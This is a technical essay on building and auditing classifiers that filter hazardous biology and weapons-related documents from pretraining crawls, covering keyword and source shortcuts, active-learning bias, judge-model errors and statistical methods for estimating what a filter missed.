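A classifier uses whatever separates the two classes in its training set, even if it is unrelated to the definition. Hate-speech researchers have measured this effect most carefully. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six popular datasets. The creators of one had collected its 16,165 tweets by searching for 17 query words. Many of the sexist tweets in that dataset were about women commentating on football, and the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and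 "announcer".

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It called 70% of them abusive, while a manual check found that at most 5% were. They then removed a few words from the dataset and repeated the original test:

| Words available to the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All | 80.5 |
| All except the 17 query words | 76.3 |
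| All except 25 topic words unrelated to abuse | 74.7 |

The removed words were about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The classifier scored only 53.0 to 61.7 on the other five datasets, while classifiers trained on two datasets closer to random samples scored about 85 on each other's data.

Part of that contrast may come from the texts themselves. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied both kinds of sampling to the same two collections of comments. Topic-based samples were harder to classify (F1 for abusive comments was 52 versus 66 in one collection and 29 versus 34 in the other), but the difference between the collections was larger. They concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. However, they tested each classifier only on the kind of sample it was trained on, so they didn't measure how well a classifier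 trained on topic-based samples works on other kinds of text, which is what matters for a filter.

Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of Nigerian tweets does test this. They first drew training tweets using their lists of hateful terms and targeted groups, then ran 25 rounds of active learning, labelling 100 tweets from the top-scoring tenth in each round. They also collected a second test set from the tweets that ten trained models scored highest.

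| Sample | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful tweets with no listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-based training | 1,607 | about a third | 7.5% |
| Active-learning training | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Top-scored test | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
| Random test | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

Active learning closed most of the gap between the keyword sample and the random one, even though it started from a classifier trained on the keyword sample. This probably explains why the tweets it selected trained better classifiers.

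The models' average precision was about 82% on the top-scored tweets, but even the best model reached only 34% on the random ones. No threshold gave that model both precision and recall above 50%. Removing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would have caught 60% of the hateful ones, and removing the top 10% would have caught 76%. The remaining quarter or so ranked in the bottom 90%, where no practical filter would find them. The exact share is uncertain because it is based on only about 12 tweets.

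Rarity alone lowers average precision, so it is cleaner to compare training sets using the same base model and the same random test set. On the random Nigerian tweets, the model had an average precision of 22.5% when fine-tuned on the Nigerian tweets, but only 0.6%, barely better than guessing, when fine-tuned on a US dataset. The US-trained version scored 84.2% on held-out US posts. It gave very high scores to tweets containing a common Hausa greeting, because one of the words is spelled like an American slur.

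The risk that the classifier relies too heavily on keywords depends on where the negatives come from. If positives and negatives are both keyword hits, as in O'Brien and colleagues' crawl documents, the keywords alone can't separate them well. But if all the positives contain listed terms and the negatives are random documents, of which 7.5% contain them, the presence of the terms multiplies the odds that a page is hazardous by about 13. Their absence becomes almost proof that a page is harmless, so the classifier misses the cluster of hazardous documents written in plain language.

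Wiegand and colleagues suggest listing the words most strongly associated with each class, picking out those unrelated to the definition, and adding random documents that contain them. This works well for a word like "football" but less well for technical terms, because experts often disagree about whether a term is part of the hazard, and pages containing such terms need labels from the judge. It also corrects only for words that somebody noticed. The more general remedy is to add positives that other searches found, especially ones that contain no listed terms.

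### Learning the source instead of the subject

In the football dataset, one author had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two others had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on it by recognising three people's habits. Some researchers added author information to their classifiers and reported better results, but Wiegand and colleagues expect most of the improvement would disappear on other data.

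The equivalent for a hazard filter is a classifier that has learned to treat academic prose as a sign of hazard, because its positives were journal papers and its negatives web pages. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting papers in other formats, adding labelled web pages, and using general biology papers as negatives. They also added texts on cybersecurity, chemistry, physics, economics and law, all labelled negative. (A team that reused this dataset for a filter covering chemical or radiological weapons would need to relabel some of those.)

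Their counts suggest that the rewrites may have introduced a shortcut of their own:

| Kind of training document | Share positive |
|---|---|
| Existing labelled collections | 21% |
| Rewrites | 71% |
| Crawl pages labelled by the judge | 11% |

The difference arose because the team rewrote every hazardous paper three times but only a sample of the harmless ones. A small language model wrote all of these texts, probably in a recognisable style. The classifier could therefore have learned that an exam or lecture in that style is likely to be hazardous, whatever its subject. O'Brien and colleagues don't report a test for this. The test documents contain similar rewrites (58% of them positive), so using this shortcut would have raised the classifier's test scores too.

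A team can avoid the problem by rewriting harmless papers at the same rate as hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 89,000 harmless rewrites, instead of 18,575, to bring the share of positives among the rewrites down to 34%, the share in the whole training set. Or they could have kept about 9,600 of the 45,801 hazardous rewrites, with little loss of variety.

A rewritten lecture still doesn't sound like a real one, even when the formats match. Real lectures wander off the subject, and real forum posts contain spelling mistakes, abbreviations and half-finished explanations. The classifier can learn these features only from positives found in the crawl, so finding even a few dozen real forum posts is worth some effort.

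### Harmless science that the filter removes

Li and colleagues excluded keyword matches from the general biology papers they used as negatives, so those papers include few harmless ones on the hazardous topics. The judge's labels on keyword hits supplied some of these hard negatives, but a classifier trained on too few of them will treat the topic itself as hazardous.

The average error rate hides this kind of mistake. Suppose a filter for the broad target wrongly removes 1% of the 396 million negatives, or about 4 million documents. If the errors were spread evenly, the loss would matter little. But if harmless biology makes up 2% of the crawl, or 8 million documents, and nearly all of the errors fall there, the filter would remove about half of it. Even then, the score on a general-knowledge test with a handful of biology questions might hardly change.

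With a threshold of 0.0105, O'Brien and colleagues removed 53% of the keyword hits in the last-stage data, or about 4.4 million documents. If the share flagged at 0.5 is close to the true share of positives, around three in five of the removed documents were harmless. The team replaced the removed documents with other keyword hits that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This is sensible, but it can't restore a subject that the filter has removed almost entirely.

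Toxicity filters can remove mentions of some groups more often than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filtering methods on samples of the public web to see whose names they removed. One toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, and another removed 0.89% and 0.21%. Among the Western women whose names the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

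The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. One classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Quality filters, which keep text resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages, were a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged. Quality filters would probably do even worse on hazardous science, because much of it is well-written academic prose.

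Stranisci and Hardmeier's method also applies to biology and chemistry, which they didn't study. A team can classify a random sample of the crawl by subject and report the share the filter removes from each, such as microbiology course notes, public-health pages, agricultural advice and veterinary medicine. Where the share is high, the judge labels some of the removed pages, and the team adds the harmless ones to the training set as hard negatives.

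Adding hard negatives will also make the classifier label some similar positives as harmless, so the team should check recall on held-out positives after each addition. If recall falls, the definition may depend on details that a small classifier can't detect, and the developer has to choose between losing harmless science and keeping some hazardous text. For the narrow target, it is usually better to lose the harmless pages.

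### Does active selection need correcting?

Active learning picks unusual and difficult documents, so the classifier's average error on them differs from its average error on the crawl. Training minimises the wrong average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. If the pool has *N* documents, the team labels *M* in total, and the *m*th document had a probability *q* of being the next choice, its weight is

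1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

When every remaining document is equally likely to be chosen next, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. Documents that the selection rule favours get less weight, and the others get more. Like the sampling weights described earlier, these weights work only if every document has some chance of being selected. A team can ensure this by choosing documents at random some of the time.

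The weights remove the bias that active learning introduces, but this doesn't always improve the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression, but made small neural networks slightly worse or no better at classifying images. They suggest this is because two biases partly cancel. A neural network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its training error too low, while active learning picks hard examples, which raises the training error. The weights remove only the second bias, so it no longer offsets the first.

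Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested that explanation with a kind of network that overfits less, where the weights should have helped if the explanation were right. On nine regression datasets, the weights removed the bias but made practically no difference to the predictions. The researchers suspect that uneven weights add as much random variation as they remove bias. However, the paper is inconsistent about which of the two biases was larger in these networks, which makes the result harder to interpret. Neither study involved rare text or a pretrained language model, but both give reason to doubt that weighting would help a neural filter.

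A more basic objection for the narrow target is that the weights restore the proportions of the crawl, in which positives are 1 in 100,000. Training then minimizes the average error over the crawl, which is the wrong goal because a classifier that calls everything harmless is wrong only once in 100,000 documents. Suppose a team labels 75,000 documents one at a time, choosing a tenth of them at random and the rest by highest score. Each random document gets a weight of about 10, and each document chosen by score gets at most 0.0002. The random documents would contain only 0.075 positives on average, and the positives found by score would have too little weight to affect training much.

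A team training a neural filter should therefore leave these weights out of the training loss and use them only for measurement, where Farquhar and colleagues expect them to help with little downside. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) likewise found that unweighted error estimates from actively chosen examples were biased. The team has to record the selection probabilities during selection, because it can't reconstruct them later. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that even correct weights don't make the sample equivalent to a random one.

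### When selection repeats the judge's mistakes

Selection can also multiply label errors. Suppose the judge wrongly labels one kind of harmless page as hazardous, and 1 in 2,000 documents is of this kind. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. But once the classifier has learned from a few, most-likely-positive sampling will select more of them, and the crawl contains 200,000, or 50 for every narrow positive. The judge will label each one hazardous, so the yield will look excellent because it counts these errors as positives.

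The judge's false negatives are harder to notice than its false positives. If the judge rejects hazardous pages written in plain language, the classifier learns to give such pages low scores. They then stop being selected for labeling, so nobody sees the error.

In the closest real example, the bias seems to have come from the model that chose the documents, not from the labels. In *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid the keyword bias that Wiegand and colleagues had described by training a deliberately weak classifier on older datasets. They took every tweet it classified as hateful, added a random 5% of the others, and had people label them all. In the English training data, 74% of the positive tweets were merely profane and only 9% were hate speech, presumably because the classifier had learned from the older datasets to select tweets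 with swear words. In Hindi, where the classifier had learned from a different dataset, the profane share was 17%, so the result depends heavily on what the first model has learned.

Human labellers also pass their mistakes on to the classifier. Razo and Kübler cite research in which labellers too often marked posts in African-American English as abusive, and classifiers trained on their labels did the same. Telling the labellers about the dialect reduced the problem. Similarly, a hazard judge can be given a written note on each kind of page it tends to get wrong.

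The usual test scores can't reveal errors of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues used labels from the same judge model in their training, validation and test sets, so a classifier that copied the judge's mistakes would have scored higher. Experts have to check the judge's rejections as well as its positives. For example, if they reread 200 random rejections from the roughly 66,000 in that project and found six that were hazardous, that would imply about 2,000 missed positives, equal to nearly a quarter of the 8,538 the judge found.

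Experts can start with the labels on which a second judge, built on a different model, disagrees with the first, since those labels are more likely to be wrong. This won't catch mistakes that both models make, so the experts should also check some of the labels on which the judges agree.

### Checking for these biases

The team can test whether the classifier depends too much on the keyword list by masking the listed terms. They replace every listed term in some held-out positives with a neutral placeholder and score the documents again. Recall normally drops somewhat, because the terms carry real information, so the team can compare this drop with the drop from masking the same number of other technical words. If masking the listed terms lowers recall from 90% to 40% and masking the other words lowers it only to 80%, the classifier relies too much on the list. The team can also insert listed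 terms into harmless pages to check whether the classifier wrongly flags them.

To test for source shortcuts, the team trains the classifier without any page from a fifth of the websites, tests it on those sites, and repeats this until every site has been held out once. The same procedure works for formats and search methods. For example, the team can train on positives from the keyword search and test on those that only the embedding search found. A large drop in recall means the classifier has learned something specific to the documents it trained on. With only 50 held-out positives, a recall of 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so small differences could be noise.

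The last check is to run the classifier on perhaps 100,000 random documents from the crawl, which requires no labels at first. For the broad target, the corrected scores should add up to about 1,000. A total of 3,000 would mean that the scores are still too high or the assumed prevalence is wrong. For the narrow target, the sample should contain about one positive. If the filter flags 500 documents, nearly all are false positives, and at that rate it would remove about 2 million harmless documents from the whole crawl. Sorting the 500 by website, subject, format and language usually shows that a few types of page account for most of the errors.

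It also helps to score the same random documents with a second classifier whose positives came from a different search, because pages that only one classifier flags are good candidates for the judge. Low scores from both are weak evidence that a page is harmless, since any classifier trained without examples from a missed cluster will give that cluster low scores.

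## Measuring what the search missed

A filter classifier can do very well in testing and still miss a large share of the hazardous documents in the crawl, because the test documents usually come from the same searches as the training documents. If the keyword and embedding searches both miss a certain kind of hazardous document, that kind is absent from the training and test sets, so the classifier never learns to recognise it and the test results don't include those misses.

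Suppose the searches for the narrow target can reach only 2,400 of the 4,000 positives and miss the clusters containing the other 1,600. The classifier flags 95% of the held-out positives, so the team reports 95% recall. If it flags only 20% of the 1,600 positives in the missed clusters, it catches 2,280 + 320 = 2,600 positives, and its true recall is 65%. A bigger test set from the same searches would only measure the 95% more precisely. The 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their keyword list had the same weakness.

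Rechecking flagged documents measures precision, so it can't show how many harmful documents the search missed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to rescore documents that its harm classifier had rated 3 or higher. The language model gave a lower score to 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4. The paper points out that this rescoring provides no information about harmful documents the classifier had rated below 3.

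### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

Synthetic test documents avoid the bias of the searches but can be misleading in other ways. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made some from a model's answers to exam questions. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The harmful ones were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, written by a version of the same model without the usual refusal training.

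The team compared six methods, some of them variants of one another:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful
- a comparison of two models' predictions, which marks a document as harmful if a model specialised in hazardous text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a very fast classifier based on words and word pairs
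- a count of hazardous names from a list, relative to the document's length (the team left this one out of the F1 comparison because it targets only some kinds of harm)

The prompted model had an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one 0.94. The researchers then tested three filters by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. The fine-tuned classifier worked well on its own. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing them. Adding the prompted model as a second step surprisingly led to slightly higher accuracy on the hazardous questions than using no filter, as described earlier.

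The team therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering with it at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the true share removed could be about 22% to 44%.

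Chen and colleagues offer two plausible explanations for the mismatch: real documents differ from synthetic ones, and a prompt can't convey the definition as well as labelled examples can. The test was also probably too easy, because every document was an answer to an exam question. There were no news reports, forum arguments or long papers containing one hazardous paragraph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage in classifying text it had written.

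The synthetic harmful documents and the final test of the trained models were both based on WMDP questions, so neither check covers hazardous knowledge outside that benchmark. The researchers also read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the definition, which is again evidence of precision. They report no check of the documents the classifier left in.

### Auditing the documents the filter left in

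The most direct way to measure what a filter missed is to label a random sample of the documents it didn't flag. This is called an audit sample. The team knows each document's chance of being selected and uses the sample only to measure the filter, not to train it.

Even a sample with no positives gives an upper bound on how many positives the filter missed. If *n* random unflagged documents are all negative, the 95% upper bound for the share of positives among all unflagged documents is about 3/*n*, or about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. This is the earlier rule of thumb, that a 95% chance of finding one positive takes about 3/*p* random labels, solved for *p*. An example in *FOMO* (2021), a paper on legal document searches, uses the same reasoning to conclude that something that never appears in 100,000 documents probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 33,381.

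A filter for the broad target might flag 25 million documents, about 3.9 million of them positive, and leave 375 million in the crawl. If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents contains no positives, the filter has missed at most about 375,000. Its recall is then at least 3.9 / (3.9 + 0.375), or about 91%. At a minute per document, an expert could read the whole sample in about 50 hours.

The crawl has 4 million broad positives, however, so 100,000 of them are still among the unflagged documents, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents would have only a 45% chance of containing none. A single positive in the sample would raise the upper bound to 0.16% and lower the minimum recall to 87%.

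Reports can easily overstate how precise such audits are. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises legal-software vendors for describing a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a "margin of error of ±2%". That margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, not to recall. For the broad target, 2,400 random documents from the whole crawl would contain about 24 positives. If the filter had caught 22 of them, the 95% interval for its recall would be 73% to 99%.

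The best single estimate of recall can also be biased. In an example from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000, so its true recall is 25%. If reviewers label 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%, and about 1 audit in 20 finds no missed relevant documents, giving an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that teams evaluating their own work therefore have an incentive to use small samples.

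Webber recommends reporting an interval instead. A computer draws many plausible numbers of positives for each group, given what the sample contained, and calculates the recall for each pair. The interval covers the middle 95% of these recall values. In his simulations, this method was more accurate than the usual one based on a normal curve.

### The same audit for the narrow target

For the narrow target, 3,000 clean documents show almost nothing. Consider a filter that flags a million documents, including 3,600 of the 4,000 positives, so its true recall is 90%. The table shows what the team could conclude from random samples of the other 399 million documents if they contained no positives:

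| Unflagged documents labelled | Most positives the filter could have missed | Recall is at least | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 399,000 | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| 30,000 | 39,900 | 8% | 97% |
| 300,000 | 3,990 | 47% | 74% |
| 1.33 million | 900 | 80% | 26% |
| 3 million | 400 | 90% | 5% |

The first sample would almost certainly contain no positives, even if the filter had missed every narrow positive in the crawl. A sample of 1.33 million labels would demonstrate a recall of at least 80% if it contained no positives, but the team would probably find one or two and fail to demonstrate it. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that recall, the team would need about 6.4 million labels, which would allow up to eight positives.

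A language model can read 6.4 million documents, which is too many for experts. By the earlier estimates for O'Brien and colleagues' judge, labelling them would take between 3% and 12% of the computation used in their training run. A large developer could do this for an important model, but the judge's mistakes are a harder problem.

### How the judge's errors distort an audit

Suppose the judge catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless documents. This is what it would report for a million random documents from the whole crawl:

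| | Broad target | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the sample | 10,000 | 10 |
| Positives the judge flags | 9,000 | 9 |
| Harmless documents the judge flags | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 9,990 | 1,009 |
| Share of flagged documents that are positive | 90% | 0.9% |

For the broad target, the two kinds of error almost cancel, so the estimated prevalence is nearly right. For the narrow target, the estimate is about 100 times too high. Dobi and colleagues give a less extreme example from content moderation, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false if 0.1% of content breaks the rules. They therefore tune their judge's prompt mainly to avoid false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

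There is a standard correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. If *r* is the judge's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate, then

true prevalence = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the narrow example this is (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which correctly gives 1 in 100,000. But the team has to know *f* almost exactly. If it used 0.0009 for *f*, the corrected prevalence would be 12 times the true value, and if it used 0.0011, the result would be negative. Estimating *f* accurately enough to get the prevalence within about 50% of its true value would take around 40 million harmless documents with expert labels.

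Corrected results do fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the false-positive rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when *f* is more than about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The broad target is at that limit. For the narrow target, the team should skip the correction and have experts read everything the judge flagged. At a minute each, 1,009 documents would take about 17 hours, and the roughly 6,400 flagged in the 6.4-million-document audit would take just over 100 hours.

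Rereading the flagged documents doesn't recover the positives the judge missed. If the judge's recall is *r*, the upper bound after a clean audit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *r*). In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for automated sales conversations caught only about a fifth of the problems. With a judge like that, a clean audit of 3,000 documents would show only that the filter's recall for the broad target was at least 68%, instead of 91%. The paper argues that when such a judge flags almost no problems, human labels are needed to work out the true rate.

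The judge's recall is also probably lower among unflagged documents than elsewhere, because the filter classifier has learned to let through the kinds of hazardous page the judge rejects. Experts should therefore read a random part of the audit without seeing the judge's labels. For the broad target, they can label the whole sample themselves. For the narrow target, a few thousand documents rejected by the judge would almost certainly contain no positives, so the team has to test the judge on known positives from as many formats as possible.

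### Audits that concentrate on likely misses

A team can label fewer documents by sampling some unflagged documents more heavily than others and weighting the results, as described earlier for strata. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, used this approach on a small scale. A second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 papers that the reviewers had excluded on their second pass, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories. Seven of the 122 should have been included. After weighting, the estimated rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%.

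That implies about 27 wrongly excluded papers, of which the team restored seven. The other 20 or so are few compared with the 1,522 in the final collection, so the screening was thorough. However, the reviewers note that the audit covers only papers their searches returned. A filter team that audited only its keyword hits would likewise not count the hazardous documents its keywords missed.

Dobi and colleagues vary the sampling rate from item to item, using scores from an existing classifier. Without their adjustment for how many people saw each item, a document's sampling weight would be

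*s*^γ + ε

where *s* is its score, γ controls how strongly the audit favours high scores, and ε is a small number that gives every document some chance of selection. To draw the sample, the team gives each document a random number *U* between 0 and 1, computes −log(*U*) divided by the weight, and keeps the documents with the lowest results. This takes one pass over the crawl and very little memory. In the researchers' simulations, values of γ between 0.5 and 2 worked reasonably well. Much higher values made the estimates worse, because a few documents with large correction weights dominated the result.

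For the narrow target, suppose that 300 of the 400 missed positives are among the 4 million documents that scored just below the threshold. Labelling 100,000 of those documents would find seven or eight positives, enough for a rough estimate of 300 with a standard error of about 110. The same number of labels spread over all unflagged documents would probably find none. But the other 100 missed positives are scattered among 395 million lower-scoring documents, and even if 100,000 labels there found no positives, there could still be almost 12,000.

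A score-weighted audit is therefore good at measuring near misses but not at detecting missed clusters, which by definition have low scores. More adaptive methods have a similar weakness. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes one that updates its sampling rates after each batch of labels, and proves that its estimates approach the true value as labels accumulate. But if only 100 of 395 million low-scoring documents are positive, a team could run out of money before finding one.

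### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture–recapture, also works for documents. If one team finds *A* positives, another finds *B*, and *C* of them are the same, the total is about

*A* × *B* / *C*

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give a more accurate formula for the number that both teams missed:

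(*A* − *C* + 1)(*B* − *C* + 1) / *C*

In one medical review, one author had found 177 relevant papers and another had found 265, with 171 in common. Together they had found 271 papers, and the formula gave an estimate of about four missed.

The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. In a public health example, two lists of 323 and 101 people had only three in common. The estimated total was 11,014, with a standard deviation of 7,638.

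For the narrow target, suppose two teams each find 1,600 of the 4,000 positives. If their searches were unrelated, they would have about 640 in common, and the formula would correctly estimate a total of 4,000. The method needs no labels on randomly sampled documents, which makes it attractive when positives are very rare. But it assumes that every positive is equally easy to find, and that one team finding a document doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it.

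Both assumptions are doubtful for hazardous text. Journal papers full of technical terms are easy for both teams to find and plain-language pages are hard for both, so the teams will find many of the same documents. If they had 1,000 in common, they would have found 2,200 different positives, and the estimated total would be only about 2,560. They would believe they had found 86% of the positives when the true figure was 55%. The formula's standard deviation would be only about 30, so they would see no sign of the error in the result. Webster and Kemp say that the method fails worst when some group is hard for both searchers to reach.

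The estimate will instead be too high if one team searches mainly for papers and the other mainly for forum posts, because they will find few documents in common. The second team should therefore search for every type of document, but with its own seeds, keyword list, embedding model and judge. Both teams should count a document and its near-copies as one, since a popular document with 50 reposts could otherwise account for much of the overlap.

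A single team can use several classifiers in place of a second team. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, had five classifiers search the same collection, each learning only from the documents that it had proposed. They estimated the number of missed documents from how many relevant ones exactly one classifier had found (*f*₁) and how many exactly two had found (*f*₂):

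missed documents ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If many documents were found by only one classifier, that suggests many others were missed by all of them. In one test on 2,481 documents, the classifiers had found 92 relevant ones after 500 labels. Exactly one classifier found 40 of these (*f*₁), and exactly two found 33 (*f*₂). The estimated total was 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145, and the true total was 120.

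This formula allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but then it gives only a lower bound. Almost 5% of the documents in that test were relevant, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would work when only 1 in 100,000 is relevant. Classifiers that share a judge and a seed set would also miss many of the same documents. If the estimate is that many positives are still missing, the team should keep searching, but a low estimate isn't a good reason to stop.

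### Planting known positives

Another check is to hide known positives in the pool and count how many the search and the filter find. Bron and colleagues describe a related method from legal review, in which reviewers label random documents until they have ten relevant ones. They then start the search from scratch, without telling the software about the ten, and stop when it has found them all. Finding all ten shows with 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%. Collecting ten relevant documents this way would take about 1,000 random labels for the broad target and a million for the narrow one.

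A team with a narrow target has to plant documents that it obtained in some other way, so the result applies only to documents like those. Ideally, the people who choose the documents haven't seen the keyword list or the seeds, and the documents include formats and languages that are scarce in the training set. If the filter catches all of 59 planted documents, its recall on such documents is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If it misses most of the planted forum posts, the team has found a weakness without labelling any random pages.

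Planted documents should go through the whole pipeline as ordinary web pages, because extracting text or splitting long documents can also cause misses. For the narrow target, the team should use existing positives it has kept out of training, rather than writing new weapons-relevant text. It must also keep the planted copies in a separate test version of the crawl, so they can't end up in the model's training data.

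### Testing a trained model

The final check is to train a language model on the filtered crawl and test its knowledge. This measures the outcome the developer cares about and doesn't depend on the judge. It also captures the effect of hazardous text inside documents that were labelled negative. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, many of the documents left in contained a few medical tokens. Those tokens would not be counted in an audit of whole documents, but a model can still learn from them.

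Ideally, researchers also train a second model on the unfiltered crawl to see what the first would have learned without the filter. This is expensive at full size. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all their pretraining runs. Smaller models cost less, but they may learn too little for a filter to make a visible difference. In Chen and colleagues' main result, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance.

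Multiple-choice scores also partly measure skill at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP. Three language models that saw only the answer choices, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. The team set aside the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly and reported the rest separately:

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions |
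|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered with the keyword list alone | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Even on the harder questions, the filtered model scored about 10 points above chance when the answer choices were shown, but it scored no better than chance when they were hidden. The first result alone would suggest that the list had missed a lot, so the format of the test can change the conclusion about what a filter missed.

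The choice of test can also change which filter looks best. Filtering with the keyword list alone throughout training gave 35.4% on the harder multiple-choice questions and 24.4% with the choices hidden. Adding the classifier for the last stage of training gave 34.0% and 26.8%. With about 1,000 questions per test, each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points, so these results don't show that either filter is better.

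A model's test score can't be reliably converted into a recall figure for the filter. Once the model scores at chance, the test can't distinguish a filter that caught 95% of the positives from one that caught 99%. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, notes that the model can still learn from documents the filter misses. But it doesn't vary the quality of the classifier, so it can't show how much a given number of misses matters.

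Testing the trained model is even less informative about single documents. At 1,200 tokens each, the 400 narrow positives left in the earlier example would contain about 480,000 tokens, roughly a millionth of the crawl. Removing them would almost certainly not change a benchmark score, though one of them might contain the detail the developer wanted to keep out. A small test model may also fail to learn something that a larger model would learn from the same page.

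The team can still use the results to decide where to look. If the model gives correct answers on one topic with the choices hidden, the team can search the filtered crawl for passages that contain those answers and have the judge label them. Any positives can seed another round of searching.
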